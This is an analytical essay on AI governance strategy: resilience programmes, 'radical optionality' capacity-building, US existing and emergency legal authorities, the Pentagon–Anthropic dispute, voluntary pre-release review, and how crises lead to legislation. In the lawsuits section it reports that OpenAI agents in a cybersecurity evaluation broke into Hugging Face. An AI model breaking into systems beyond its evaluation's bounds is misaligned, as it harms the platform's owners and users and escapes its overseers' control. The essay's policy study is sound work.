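If governments adopted this programme in 2027 and very dangerous systems appeared in 2029, many of the defences would be unfinished. Better-defended hospitals and power grids would still be useful, and so would any experts the government had hired. But resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for being good at these. In May 2026 they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing requirements.

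Slow diffusion would not protect anyone in the meantime, because an attacker can use a new model without reorganising a company or waiting for a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, which is why they call investment in resilience urgent. Their programme can start now, but it depends on a government that can carry it out in time. They also argue that choosing restrictions instead would delay proliferation by at most a few months, because open models follow so closely behind the best closed ones. Even a delay that short might matter in 2029, however.

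Relying on safeguards that work only when AI is in wide use would lead to a more serious loss. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and to shut down systems that misbehave. A developer that uses a new model for its own research might skip much of that process, and outsiders might not know. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which they say needs separate treatment. They think AI will be fairly easy to control, partly because they expect people working with AI to remain about as capable as AI working alone. That reason would no longer apply if AI working alone pulled ahead by 2029.

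Some of the programme would be irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. A government could stop further releases but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

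## The case for building government capacity before writing rules

A government that mobilises, halts AI development or builds resilience slowly may regret it if AI arrives earlier or later than expected. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, two legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), want a strategy that depends less on timing. Under their strategy, radical optionality, governments would hold off on heavy regulation while building the staff, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later.

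Winter and Bullock rest the argument on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

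The first assumption is modest. Bullock (2026) restated it in July with a horizon of about 15 years and thought even a small chance was enough. The second is more contentious because it is the main reason for not writing strict rules now. MIRI's researchers see less to gain from waiting because they are already convinced of the danger. The fourth explains the urgency, since someone who thought a government could hire and organise its experts within a few months could accept the other three and still put off acting.

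### Between the market and strict precaution

Winter and Bullock think that leaving a new technology to the market is usually wise. But they worry about how a government that has relied on the market would respond to a sudden threat to national security. Without experts or good information, it might regulate harshly and badly, harming companies without protecting the public. Even people who dislike regulation therefore have a reason to want competent regulators.

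Winter and Bullock also reject the strict form of the *precautionary principle*, under which nobody may do something risky until they have proved it safe. Every revolutionary technology carries some risk, so the principle would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Some scholars defend it because they think even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that authoritarian states would continue the research anyway, and that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so prohibiting it may risk just as much.

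Since nobody can settle that comparison scientifically, they fall back on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. They admit that this rule is almost as rough as the precautionary principle. The rule is weakest for human extinction, the risk that matters most here, because nobody would be left to look back on a technology that had caused it.

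Their strategy may be compatible with milder kinds of precaution, which weigh the downsides of regulating against those of not regulating. Their objection to Europe's approach is more practical. In a June podcast, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed the risk that European governments would regulate without the expertise to enforce their rules.

### What governments would build

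Much of the programme concerns gathering and sharing information. Companies would publish some facts about their models and send more sensitive ones to a federal agency in confidence. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Auditors would later check whether each company's safety policy was adequate and whether the company followed it. Agencies would set up secure channels to share what they learned with one another and with allies, and clearer antitrust rules would let rival companies exchange safety information.

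Governments would also test models themselves and subsidise independent testers. In the United States, Winter and Bullock would start by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, a statutory basis, more money and a wider mandate. They consider hiring the most important measure, and want agencies to employ more top experts than current rules require so that some are in reserve. A "reserve corps" of people from industry could advise officials in an emergency.

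Standards for protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets would be voluntary, though the government could make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts. Agencies rather than legislatures would define which models count as "frontier", because a definition fixed in a statute can go out of date within months. Some rules could be trigger clauses, which take effect only when a stated condition is met.

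Whistleblowers could supply information that companies leave out of their reports. As of April 2026, California law protected most employees of frontier AI companies if they reported a breach of the law. SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier AI, extended protection to reports of catastrophic risks, but only for staff whose job was to assess, manage or address those risks. An engineer who noticed such a risk while doing other work might have no protection unless somebody had broken a law.

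This gap matters because a model can be dangerous without being illegal. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released a similar model without warning and without breaking any law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would prohibit retaliation against employees who tell an appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. American railway workers already have similar protection when they report hazardous conditions.

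The EU had a comparable gap. Its whistleblower law was due to cover reports of AI Act breaches from August 2026, but generally not reports of dangers that were legal under EU law. Closing these gaps would burden companies little, though they might face more frivolous lawsuits, and an overly broad law could make it easier for employees to take trade secrets.

### What a 5% chance can justify

In one version of their essay, Winter and Bullock call on governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. The version that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter, Import AI, has the milder "extraordinary" in place of "almost unlimited". They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of wasting its money, a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on such an important transition would justify the cost a thousand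 times over.

A measure is worth its cost if the probability that it works, multiplied by the benefit if it does, is greater than the cost. When the probability is 5%, the benefit has to be more than 20 times the cost. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost at the same probability, the benefit if the measure works has to be 20,000 times the cost, or $20 trillion for a programme that costs $1 billion.

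A sum that large is conceivable if AI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. But "some positive impact" is worth much less than the whole transition. Suppose that a good transition is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, and that a successful programme raises the chance of a good one by 0.1 percentage points. Success is then worth $100 billion, and a 5% chance of success is worth $5 billion, so the programme would be worth funding at $1 billion but not at $10 billion. These numbers are invented, and anyone who includes human extinction among the bad outcomes would use a much larger figure than $100 trillion. Still, there is a limit to how much is worth spending, and it depends on how much each measure improves the odds, which Winter and Bullock do not estimate.

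Political attention is harder to expand than a budget. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, as Winter and Bullock note when they warn against banning state AI laws too early. Suppose a whistleblower bill has a 5% chance of bringing some benefit, a hiring bill has a 20% chance of bringing the same benefit, and Congress will pass only one of them. The whistleblower bill is the wrong choice even if it costs nothing. The test becomes pB > C + A, where A is the net benefit of the best alternative use of the same attention.

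Companies that try to keep many options open face a similar limit. The BCG Henderson Institute, which used the phrase "radical optionality" for a business strategy, warned that creating options is expensive, adds complexity and can lead to too much redundancy.

Some measures can also do harm. A reporting system, for example, could gather companies' secrets in one place where spies might steal them. If a measure has a 5% chance of a large benefit and a 5% chance of an equally large harm, its expected benefit is zero, even before counting its cost. Higher stakes don't change this, because they increase the harm as well as the benefit.

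Winter and Bullock allow for this by limiting their claim to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. With that limit, they make a persuasive case that governments should worry less about money. But officials still have the harder job of working out which measures qualify. An article from their institute, LawAI, proposes a more careful method, in which US agencies would apply quantified benefit-cost analysis to policies on catastrophic risk.

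### Industry, political will and power

One complaint about radical optionality is that it suits AI companies, which would avoid strict rules now and get competent regulators later. Bullock discussed this concern on the Future of Life Institute podcast *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future* (2026). He and Winter treat the companies' support as an advantage. None of the companies the Biden reporting rule would have covered objected to its basic idea, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested a larger role for CAISI.

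But they do not want companies to police themselves. A for-profit company puts its shareholders first, and a group of companies that adopts voluntary standards cannot force a member to follow them. They would therefore reform liability law to give companies stronger reasons to avoid causing harm.

That is a fair answer to the charge that they trust industry too much, but AI companies may gain money and political influence while the government prepares. If Collingridge was right, strict rules would become harder to impose each year, and the option of adopting them later, which waiting was meant to preserve, would lose value.

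The strategy also needs a government that wants to prepare. Winter and Bullock argue that their measures are more realistic than a treaty banning frontier AI or a moratorium on data centres, and that California and New York have already passed transparency laws. The Biden and Trump administrations both called for hiring more AI experts. But when Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme, Winter and Bullock concede, nobody in Washington thought the bill had a serious chance of passing. They say this has to change but don't explain how.

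The head of a think tank argues in *The current bottleneck is political will* that policymakers still worry about the wrong risks and that outreach could "wake them up", but acknowledges an interest because the think tank does this kind of outreach. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is more pessimistic about international action and suggests that rapid progress may be politically possible only in a crisis.

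A government may build capacity and then not use it. Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, warned on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3* that CAISI was "on lockdown" and could not take part in meetings or publish research. Agencies might also use their capacity badly. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that if AI makes agencies more capable but their incentives stay the same, they may produce better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. His argument is about agencies' use of AI, but it applies equally well to hiring more experts.

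Other critics fear that the government would use its new capacity too much. Winter and Bullock agree that a government that controls advanced AI might entrench itself or punish its opponents. So they do not recommend wider emergency powers, and they suggest a law against officials using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. They think testing, hiring and reporting are much harder to abuse.

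Clark supports all of their measures but is less confident on this point. He warns that a sufficiently motivated government can use a legal power far more forcefully than its drafters imagined. The Biden reporting rule is a mild example. It relied on the Defense Production Act, an emergency authority that some conservatives thought did not cover such a rule.

Winter and Bullock's main safeguard in the United States is oversight by Congress and the White House, but White House oversight is of little use if the president is the one abusing the power. A commenter on Bullock's July article also thought it would be very difficult to build up an expert staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which handles much technology regulation, because the Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can fire its members at will.

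### Clark's dilemma

Radical optionality does not fully solve a problem that Clark (2025) described in *Import AI 405*. Clark thought powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, but was reluctant to recommend policies that make sense only if it does. Until then he had advocated "no regret" measures, which would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. These included independent testing, closer monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, better security at AI companies, and investment in chip manufacturing and electricity. But he thought they would "almost certainly not" be enough if it arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

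He gave three examples of stronger actions that people would probably regret if AI arrived later.

| Action | How it might help if AI arrives soon | Why people might regret it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme security at AI companies | Makes hacking and insider threats less likely | Slows research and makes work unpleasant, so companies may later abandon it |
| Mandatory testing by third parties before release | Could catch imminent risks | Adds costs and delays, and may provoke a backlash |
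| Publicising or demonstrating specific misuses | Gets policymakers' attention | Makes later warnings less credible if nothing happens |

Publicity has a further drawback on any timeline, because it might inspire someone to attempt the misuse.

Security and testing appear on both of Clark's lists, so whether a policy is a safe bet or a risky one often depends on how far it goes rather than on its subject. Radical optionality consists mostly of safe bets. Winter and Bullock want voluntary security standards and more testing capacity, but not extreme security or a requirement that every model pass a test before release.

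Someone with short timelines might still choose to build capacity. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends considering both the probability of each timeline and a strategy's "leverage" in it, meaning its expected impact if that timeline is right. Suppose someone assigns a 70% probability to advanced AI arriving in 2028 and 30% to 2035, and thinks new government capacity would do ten times as much good in the later case. About 80% of the expected benefit then comes from the 2035 case. The investment may be wise, but it would do little to help if AI arrives in 2028, as this person thinks is more likely.

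Policy work in the United States is useful on almost any timeline, whereas work in China or in middle powers tends to be more useful on medium and long ones. Winter and Bullock make a similar point about Europe, whose regulators will probably learn less about the most advanced models because most frontier companies are American.

### When capacity comes too late

On very short timelines, a government could finish building its capacity and still have no binding rules. Suppose building capacity takes three years and passing a statute takes five. If the United States started building capacity in January 2027 and began work on the statute only when that was done, the statute would take effect in January 2035. Starting both at once would bring that forward to January 2032, which would be too late if advanced AI arrived in 2029 but in time if it arrived in 2033. Better-informed officials might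 draft a law faster, which would narrow the gap between the two approaches.

The real deadline may also fall before AI reaches any particular level of capability. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* proposes dating timelines by when the most important decisions will be made. If a president and a few chief executives make those decisions in 2028, an agency that isn't ready until 2030 will have missed them.

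Winter and Bullock's best answer is trigger clauses, because Congress could pass binding rules now that would take effect only when a model reached some dangerous capability. But Congress would still have to pass the rules, and officials would have to notice when a model met the condition. One reader of Import AI thought that noticing in time would be the harder problem. Another doubted that governments, working at their normal pace, could build auditing and testing bodies before automation overtook them.

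Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, claims that a pause also makes sense under both short and long timelines. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she argued that a policy is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing if every small change in the forecasts matters to it. A pause would at least bind companies from the start, but it would share the drawbacks of MIRI's halt if AI were still far away.

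Winter and Bullock accept that substantive regulation could become necessary and politically inevitable if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing. They think even a rushed national project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted would go better if the government already had good information and qualified staff. But they do not specify what evidence should lead a government to move from preparing to regulating, and Bullock admits that people may disagree about when that point has come.

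## How much governments can do under existing law

A government that decided it had to restrain AI immediately would have to start with the laws already in force. An *existing authority* is a power that current law gives the government, and an *emergency authority* is one that becomes available when the government declares an emergency or a national-defence need. Neither requires a new bill, so both appeal to people with short timelines. The AI Futures Project's claim that the US government could pace AI companies almost immediately depends on what these powers allow. American law matters most because most frontier companies are American.

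LawAI's 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys the main American powers and considers whether federal agencies could track and license AI chips and the training and release of frontier models without new legislation. It concludes that they could not, though several existing laws could each authorize part of this. Since then, a new president has repealed the main executive order that applied these laws to AI, and courts have begun to test the laws' limits.

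### The Defense Production Act

LawAI ranks the Defense Production Act first among these laws. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the president direct industry. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let four of the act's seven titles expire in 1953, including those that let the president requisition property and set prices. Titles I, III and VII remain, and Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of "national defense" they depend on.

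Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government place priority contracts, which companies must fill before their other orders. Agencies used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators sooner. In an AI crisis, they could use it to secure chips or cloud computing quickly, because the regulations already exist. Title I also contains a more drastic power to allocate materials, services and facilities. LawAI explains how a president might try to use this power to build a partial licensing system, by giving scarce chips only to companies that met safety requirements, or by ordering other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models.

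That plan would be vulnerable in court because it would use Title I to reduce production of a product, while presidents have normally used it to increase production. Nobody has used the allocation power since the Cold War ended, perhaps partly because its scope is uncertain. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit presidents' control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days. If it passed, even a successful chip-rationing scheme might be short-lived.

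Title III funds purchases, loans and subsidies for products that the president considers essential to national defence. Presidents have interpreted that standard broadly. In October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), some of the money went to a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that both parties now use the Act as a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. An administration could attach safety conditions to subsidies for AI chips, but a company could avoid them by turning down the money.

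Title VII is the most useful part for a government that wants to know what AI companies are doing. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, so rival developers could share safety research or even agree on a pace for larger training runs. Title VII also makes it easier to hire experts at higher salaries and allows agencies to train a reserve of outside executives for emergencies. The reserve corps that Winter and Bullock want may therefore already have a legal basis, but LawAI found no active units.

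A president can invoke section 708 quickly. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a memorandum on munitions, dated 11 June 2026, in which Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense". Section 708 requires that wording before the government can arrange agreements that companies join voluntarily.

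The Act has always been set to expire on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it more than fifty times but has also let it lapse, once for about ten months that included the Gulf War and again in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records an extension to 30 January 2026, and a defence bill then added eight months. The latest extension came in a stopgap law signed on 2 September, which funds the government until 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) listed the Act beside programmes extended to that day, so the Act probably expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

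Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is one of the few provisions that never expire. If the rest of the Act lapsed, the president could still approve a voluntary agreement among AI companies but could no longer use section 705 to demand information from them.

### Emergency economic powers and export rules

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The emergency must come in substantial part from abroad, but it need not be new. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who might be training powerful models for cyberattacks. The proposal relied on an emergency President Obama had declared almost nine years earlier. LawAI thinks a president might go further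 and require American developers to pass safety evaluations before they sell AI services abroad.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) exempts "information" and "informational materials", and it is unclear whether courts would count model weights as either. The law is also poorly suited to regulating a company that trains a model in Texas and sells it to Americans. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), policy researchers Ball and Frazier argue that a compulsory review of American companies' models would stretch IEEPA further than courts would probably accept.

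The Supreme Court has since made it riskier for an administration to claim a large new power from IEEPA's general wording. In February 2026 it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The government can still use the Act to prohibit foreign transactions, which is what most proposals for AI would involve.

Export rules can work faster than any of these powers. The Export Administration Regulations require a licence to export certain goods, software and data with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department can impose a new requirement on one company by sending it a letter. It did this to Nvidia on 26 August 2022, when it restricted sales of certain chips to China and Russia with immediate effect.

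US officials can use export controls to restrict the weights of an unpublished model in much the same way as a physical product. An "export" can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States, so a licence rule for weights could affect research inside American companies, many of which employ foreign staff. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

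Open models are harder to control because the regulations generally exempt anything already published. If officials tried to prevent publication, a developer could argue that this violated the First Amendment, as courts held in the 1990s when the government restricted encryption software. LawAI thinks the government might have a stronger case with model weights than it did with encryption software, because people cannot read weights, which only tell a computer what to do. The question is unsettled, and a developer could publish a model long before a court ruled on it.

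### Contracts and consumer protection

Federal contracts offer a slower but legally safer route. Courts generally let a president attach conditions to contracts if the conditions have a reasonably close connection with economical and efficient purchasing. LawAI thinks an order that put safety conditions into all federal AI contracts would probably survive. Contractors that supply refrigerators and air conditioners already have to report on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Conditions on grants are more doubtful, because the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress.

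A company could avoid these conditions by giving up federal business. To address this, LawAI suggested forbidding contractors from dealing with any company that broke the rules, and thought courts would probably allow it. Court approval now looks less likely, because in August 2026 a federal judge struck down a similar ban on doing business with Anthropic, though that ban rested on a different statute.

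The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC has used this power against companies with poor data security, and most of those cases ended in settlements that required better practices and outside audits. In several cases, it made companies delete models developed from illegally collected data. It could bring similar cases against a developer that released a model without reasonable precautions, even before anyone was hurt.

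However, the FTC would have to proceed one company at a time, and a court might doubt that a consumer protection law covers biological weapons. The commission's power to study an industry is more dependable, because the commission can demand confidential business information without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The White House has more influence over whether the commission uses either power now that the president can fire its members at will.

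### The 2023 reporting order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, was the first serious attempt to apply the Defense Production Act to frontier AI. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers about their most powerful models, including their security measures and safety test results. The department said it had begun requiring reports by 29 January 2024, three months after the order.

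Critics objected that the Act was about production rather than restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI considered both arguments weak, but thought the order was unusually aggressive for peacetime. Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that supply the military, whereas Biden wanted AI companies to keep reporting indefinitely. President George H. W. Bush had objected even to the one-off surveys, saying in 1992 that using section 705 for them in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on business owners and workers.

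Nobody had sued by the time LawAI published its memo, and the legal question was still unresolved when President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had lasted just under a year, and neither creating it nor ending it had required action by Congress.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every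 AI contract. Governments can therefore use contract conditions to remove safeguards as well as add them.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later noted that the two threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Hegseth did not invoke the Act, so no court decided whether it can be used to force a company to sell its product on terms it has rejected.

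A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and within days he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. He relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of them in separate courts on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
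| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the measures before it |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the other statute |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

The rulings conflict partly because the statutes differ. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that in April the appeals court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military purchasing during a war. As a result, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere.

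The final rulings disagreed more directly. Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority in Washington rejected the retaliation claim and thought Hegseth could reasonably worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. AFPI, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, argued more broadly that a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations.

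On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order against dealing with the company at all.

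The government went from a threat to a ban in three days, which offers some encouragement to people who want governments to act at once. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. But the company could still train and sell models while excluded from contracts, and by August officials were discussing how to work with it on its new one. And the purpose of the campaign was to remove limits on AI. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling lets the government treat more kinds of conduct as a supply-chain risk. If so, a later administration could try to use the same power against a company with too few safeguards.

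### Mythos and voluntary review

Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model widely because it could find and exploit software flaws. It gave access to selected companies and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take people about 20 hours. By early May 2026, the Trump administration was considering a system that would give officials first access to models like Mythos.

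Ball and Frazier argued that the Defense Production Act could not make companies submit their models for government testing. Title I of the Act concerns contracts, Title III concerns funding, and the information powers in Title VII exist mainly to help officials find weak points in supply chains. None of these clearly lets the government demand a model and test it. Their objection is stronger against mandatory testing than it would have been against Biden's order, which required companies to report facts about their models but not to submit them for government review before release.

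Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary alternative in which companies would give new models to CAISI, the government's testing body, two or three weeks before release. If the tests revealed a serious danger, CAISI would warn CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA's director could then decide that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, which would make an existing fund available to help states, businesses and others find and repair their weaknesses. Ball and Frazier thought companies would have good reasons to cooperate, because none would want to be blamed for an attack after skipping the tests, and a voluntary system might help them avoid a compulsory one.

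On 2 June, four weeks after their article appeared, Trump signed an order establishing voluntary pre-release review of up to 30 days. Mythos had prompted this new federal policy within months. The government has not published the framework made under the order.

That consent may not have been entirely free, given how regularly the administration was blocking releases by August. Companies had just seen the government try to cut off a competitor that refused its demands, and some may have thought it wiser not to argue. They may also have shared the government's concerns. Either way, their cooperation is little evidence of what would happen if a company refused and went to court.

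### The California lawsuits

States and private groups can also use existing law. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

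Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

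The nonprofits are asking for far more than the state and probably have a weaker case. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair-competition law must show that they have already lost money or property, which is hard when the main danger is in the future. The state does not have to show this, and it can point to an attack that has already happened. A victory for the nonprofits would give the United States a binding limit on frontier AI without a new statute, but appeals could take years. If timelines are short, the suits may do more good by forcing companies to disclose internal documents than by producing a final ruling, provided they reach discovery.

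### Fast measures that may not last

Existing law is more useful for gathering information about AI than for limiting its development. Officials keep what they have learned after a power lapses, while a limit is useful only as long as it remains in force. None of these laws clearly allows the federal government to stop an American company from training a model in the United States with its own money, though the allocation power in Title I of the Defense Production Act comes closest.

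A new president will take office in January 2029 and could repeal a strict executive order from Trump the same day. This is a particular problem for anyone who expects the most dangerous AI systems to appear around then. Limits that have to survive the change of government therefore need a statute passed by Congress.

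## Whether crises produce AI legislation

Congress sometimes passes a major law within weeks of a disaster. If it did the same after an AI crisis, it might enact a lasting statute in time even on short timelines. But many disasters produce no law, and Congress has later regretted parts of the laws it passed in a hurry.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how issues reach a government's agenda in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on US federal health and transport policy. Kingdon thought that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. A crisis or a bad statistic draws officials' attention to a problem. Specialists spend years refining proposals, often with no particular crisis in mind. Elections and changes in public mood alter what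 politicians will support.

A *policy window* is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. It can close because attention moves on, because politicians pass something and feel they have dealt with the problem, or because nobody has a workable proposal to offer.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the disasters that open some of these windows. He defined a *focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. He found that such events mostly help groups that are already organised. Engineers and seismologists used earthquakes to press for better preparation, but hurricanes had no comparable advocates, and Congress talked mainly about relief. Seventeen months after the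 Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989, Congress passed an oil-spill liability law that it had debated for more than a decade.

Both accounts imply that somebody has to draft the legislation before the crisis. If public attention lasts six months, and drafting and bargaining take two years, at least eighteen months of the work must already be done. Otherwise Congress will fail to act before attention fades, or will pass something hasty.

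Neither account is much use for prediction, because once the outcome is known, it is easy to attribute a law's passage to an open window or a bill's failure to a lack of political will.

### From disaster to statute

Four well-known American laws followed a crisis, after very different delays.

| Event | Law | Time from event to signature | Text available beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide deaths, October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8 months | Most of the bill |
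| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Patriot Act, October 2001 | 45 days | Many of the surveillance powers |
| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act, July 2002 | 8 months | Several older reform proposals |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Dodd–Frank Act, July 2010 | 22 months | Little |

Elixir sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that a Tennessee company made by dissolving a drug in a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling a poisonous medicine was not in itself illegal, so federal officials had to seize the elixir on the ground that an "elixir" should contain alcohol. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and after the deaths it added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it. But companies did not have to show that the drug worked, and they could start selling it after 60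 days unless officials objected. Congress corrected both weaknesses only in 1962, after another drug, thalidomide, had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly abroad.

The Patriot Act passed quickly, partly because the Justice Department had wanted many of its powers for years. Congress had rejected some of them after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. One section of the new law let investigators demand business records, and the government later used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had not authorised this, and Congress ended the practice. Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the law in the House, said the collection went far beyond what he had intended. Congress had put a sunset clause on 16 of the surveillance provisions, so that they would end in 2005 unless renewed, but it then made 14 of them permanent. This suggests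 that a sunset clause lets legislators reconsider a law but does not ensure that they will.

Enron's collapse revived several older proposals about auditors and company boards. The law professor Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that advocates had attached these proposals to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act even though research gave them little support. The Senate's version of the act became almost impossible to oppose after WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud in June 2002, and President Bush signed the law five weeks later. The audits of internal controls it required were so expensive that Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from them in 2010.

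Congress had the least draft legislation ready in 2008. It approved a bank rescue 18 days after Lehman failed, but the Treasury did not publish its plan for new regulation until the following June. One exception was the consumer protection bureau, which Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed in 2007. The Dodd–Frank Act put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. Barney Frank, who co-wrote the act, later thought this threshold was too low, and Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank failed five years later with about $209 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed looser supervision in its own review. It is therefore hard to say whether setting the threshold at $50 billion or raising it to $250 billion was the greater mistake.

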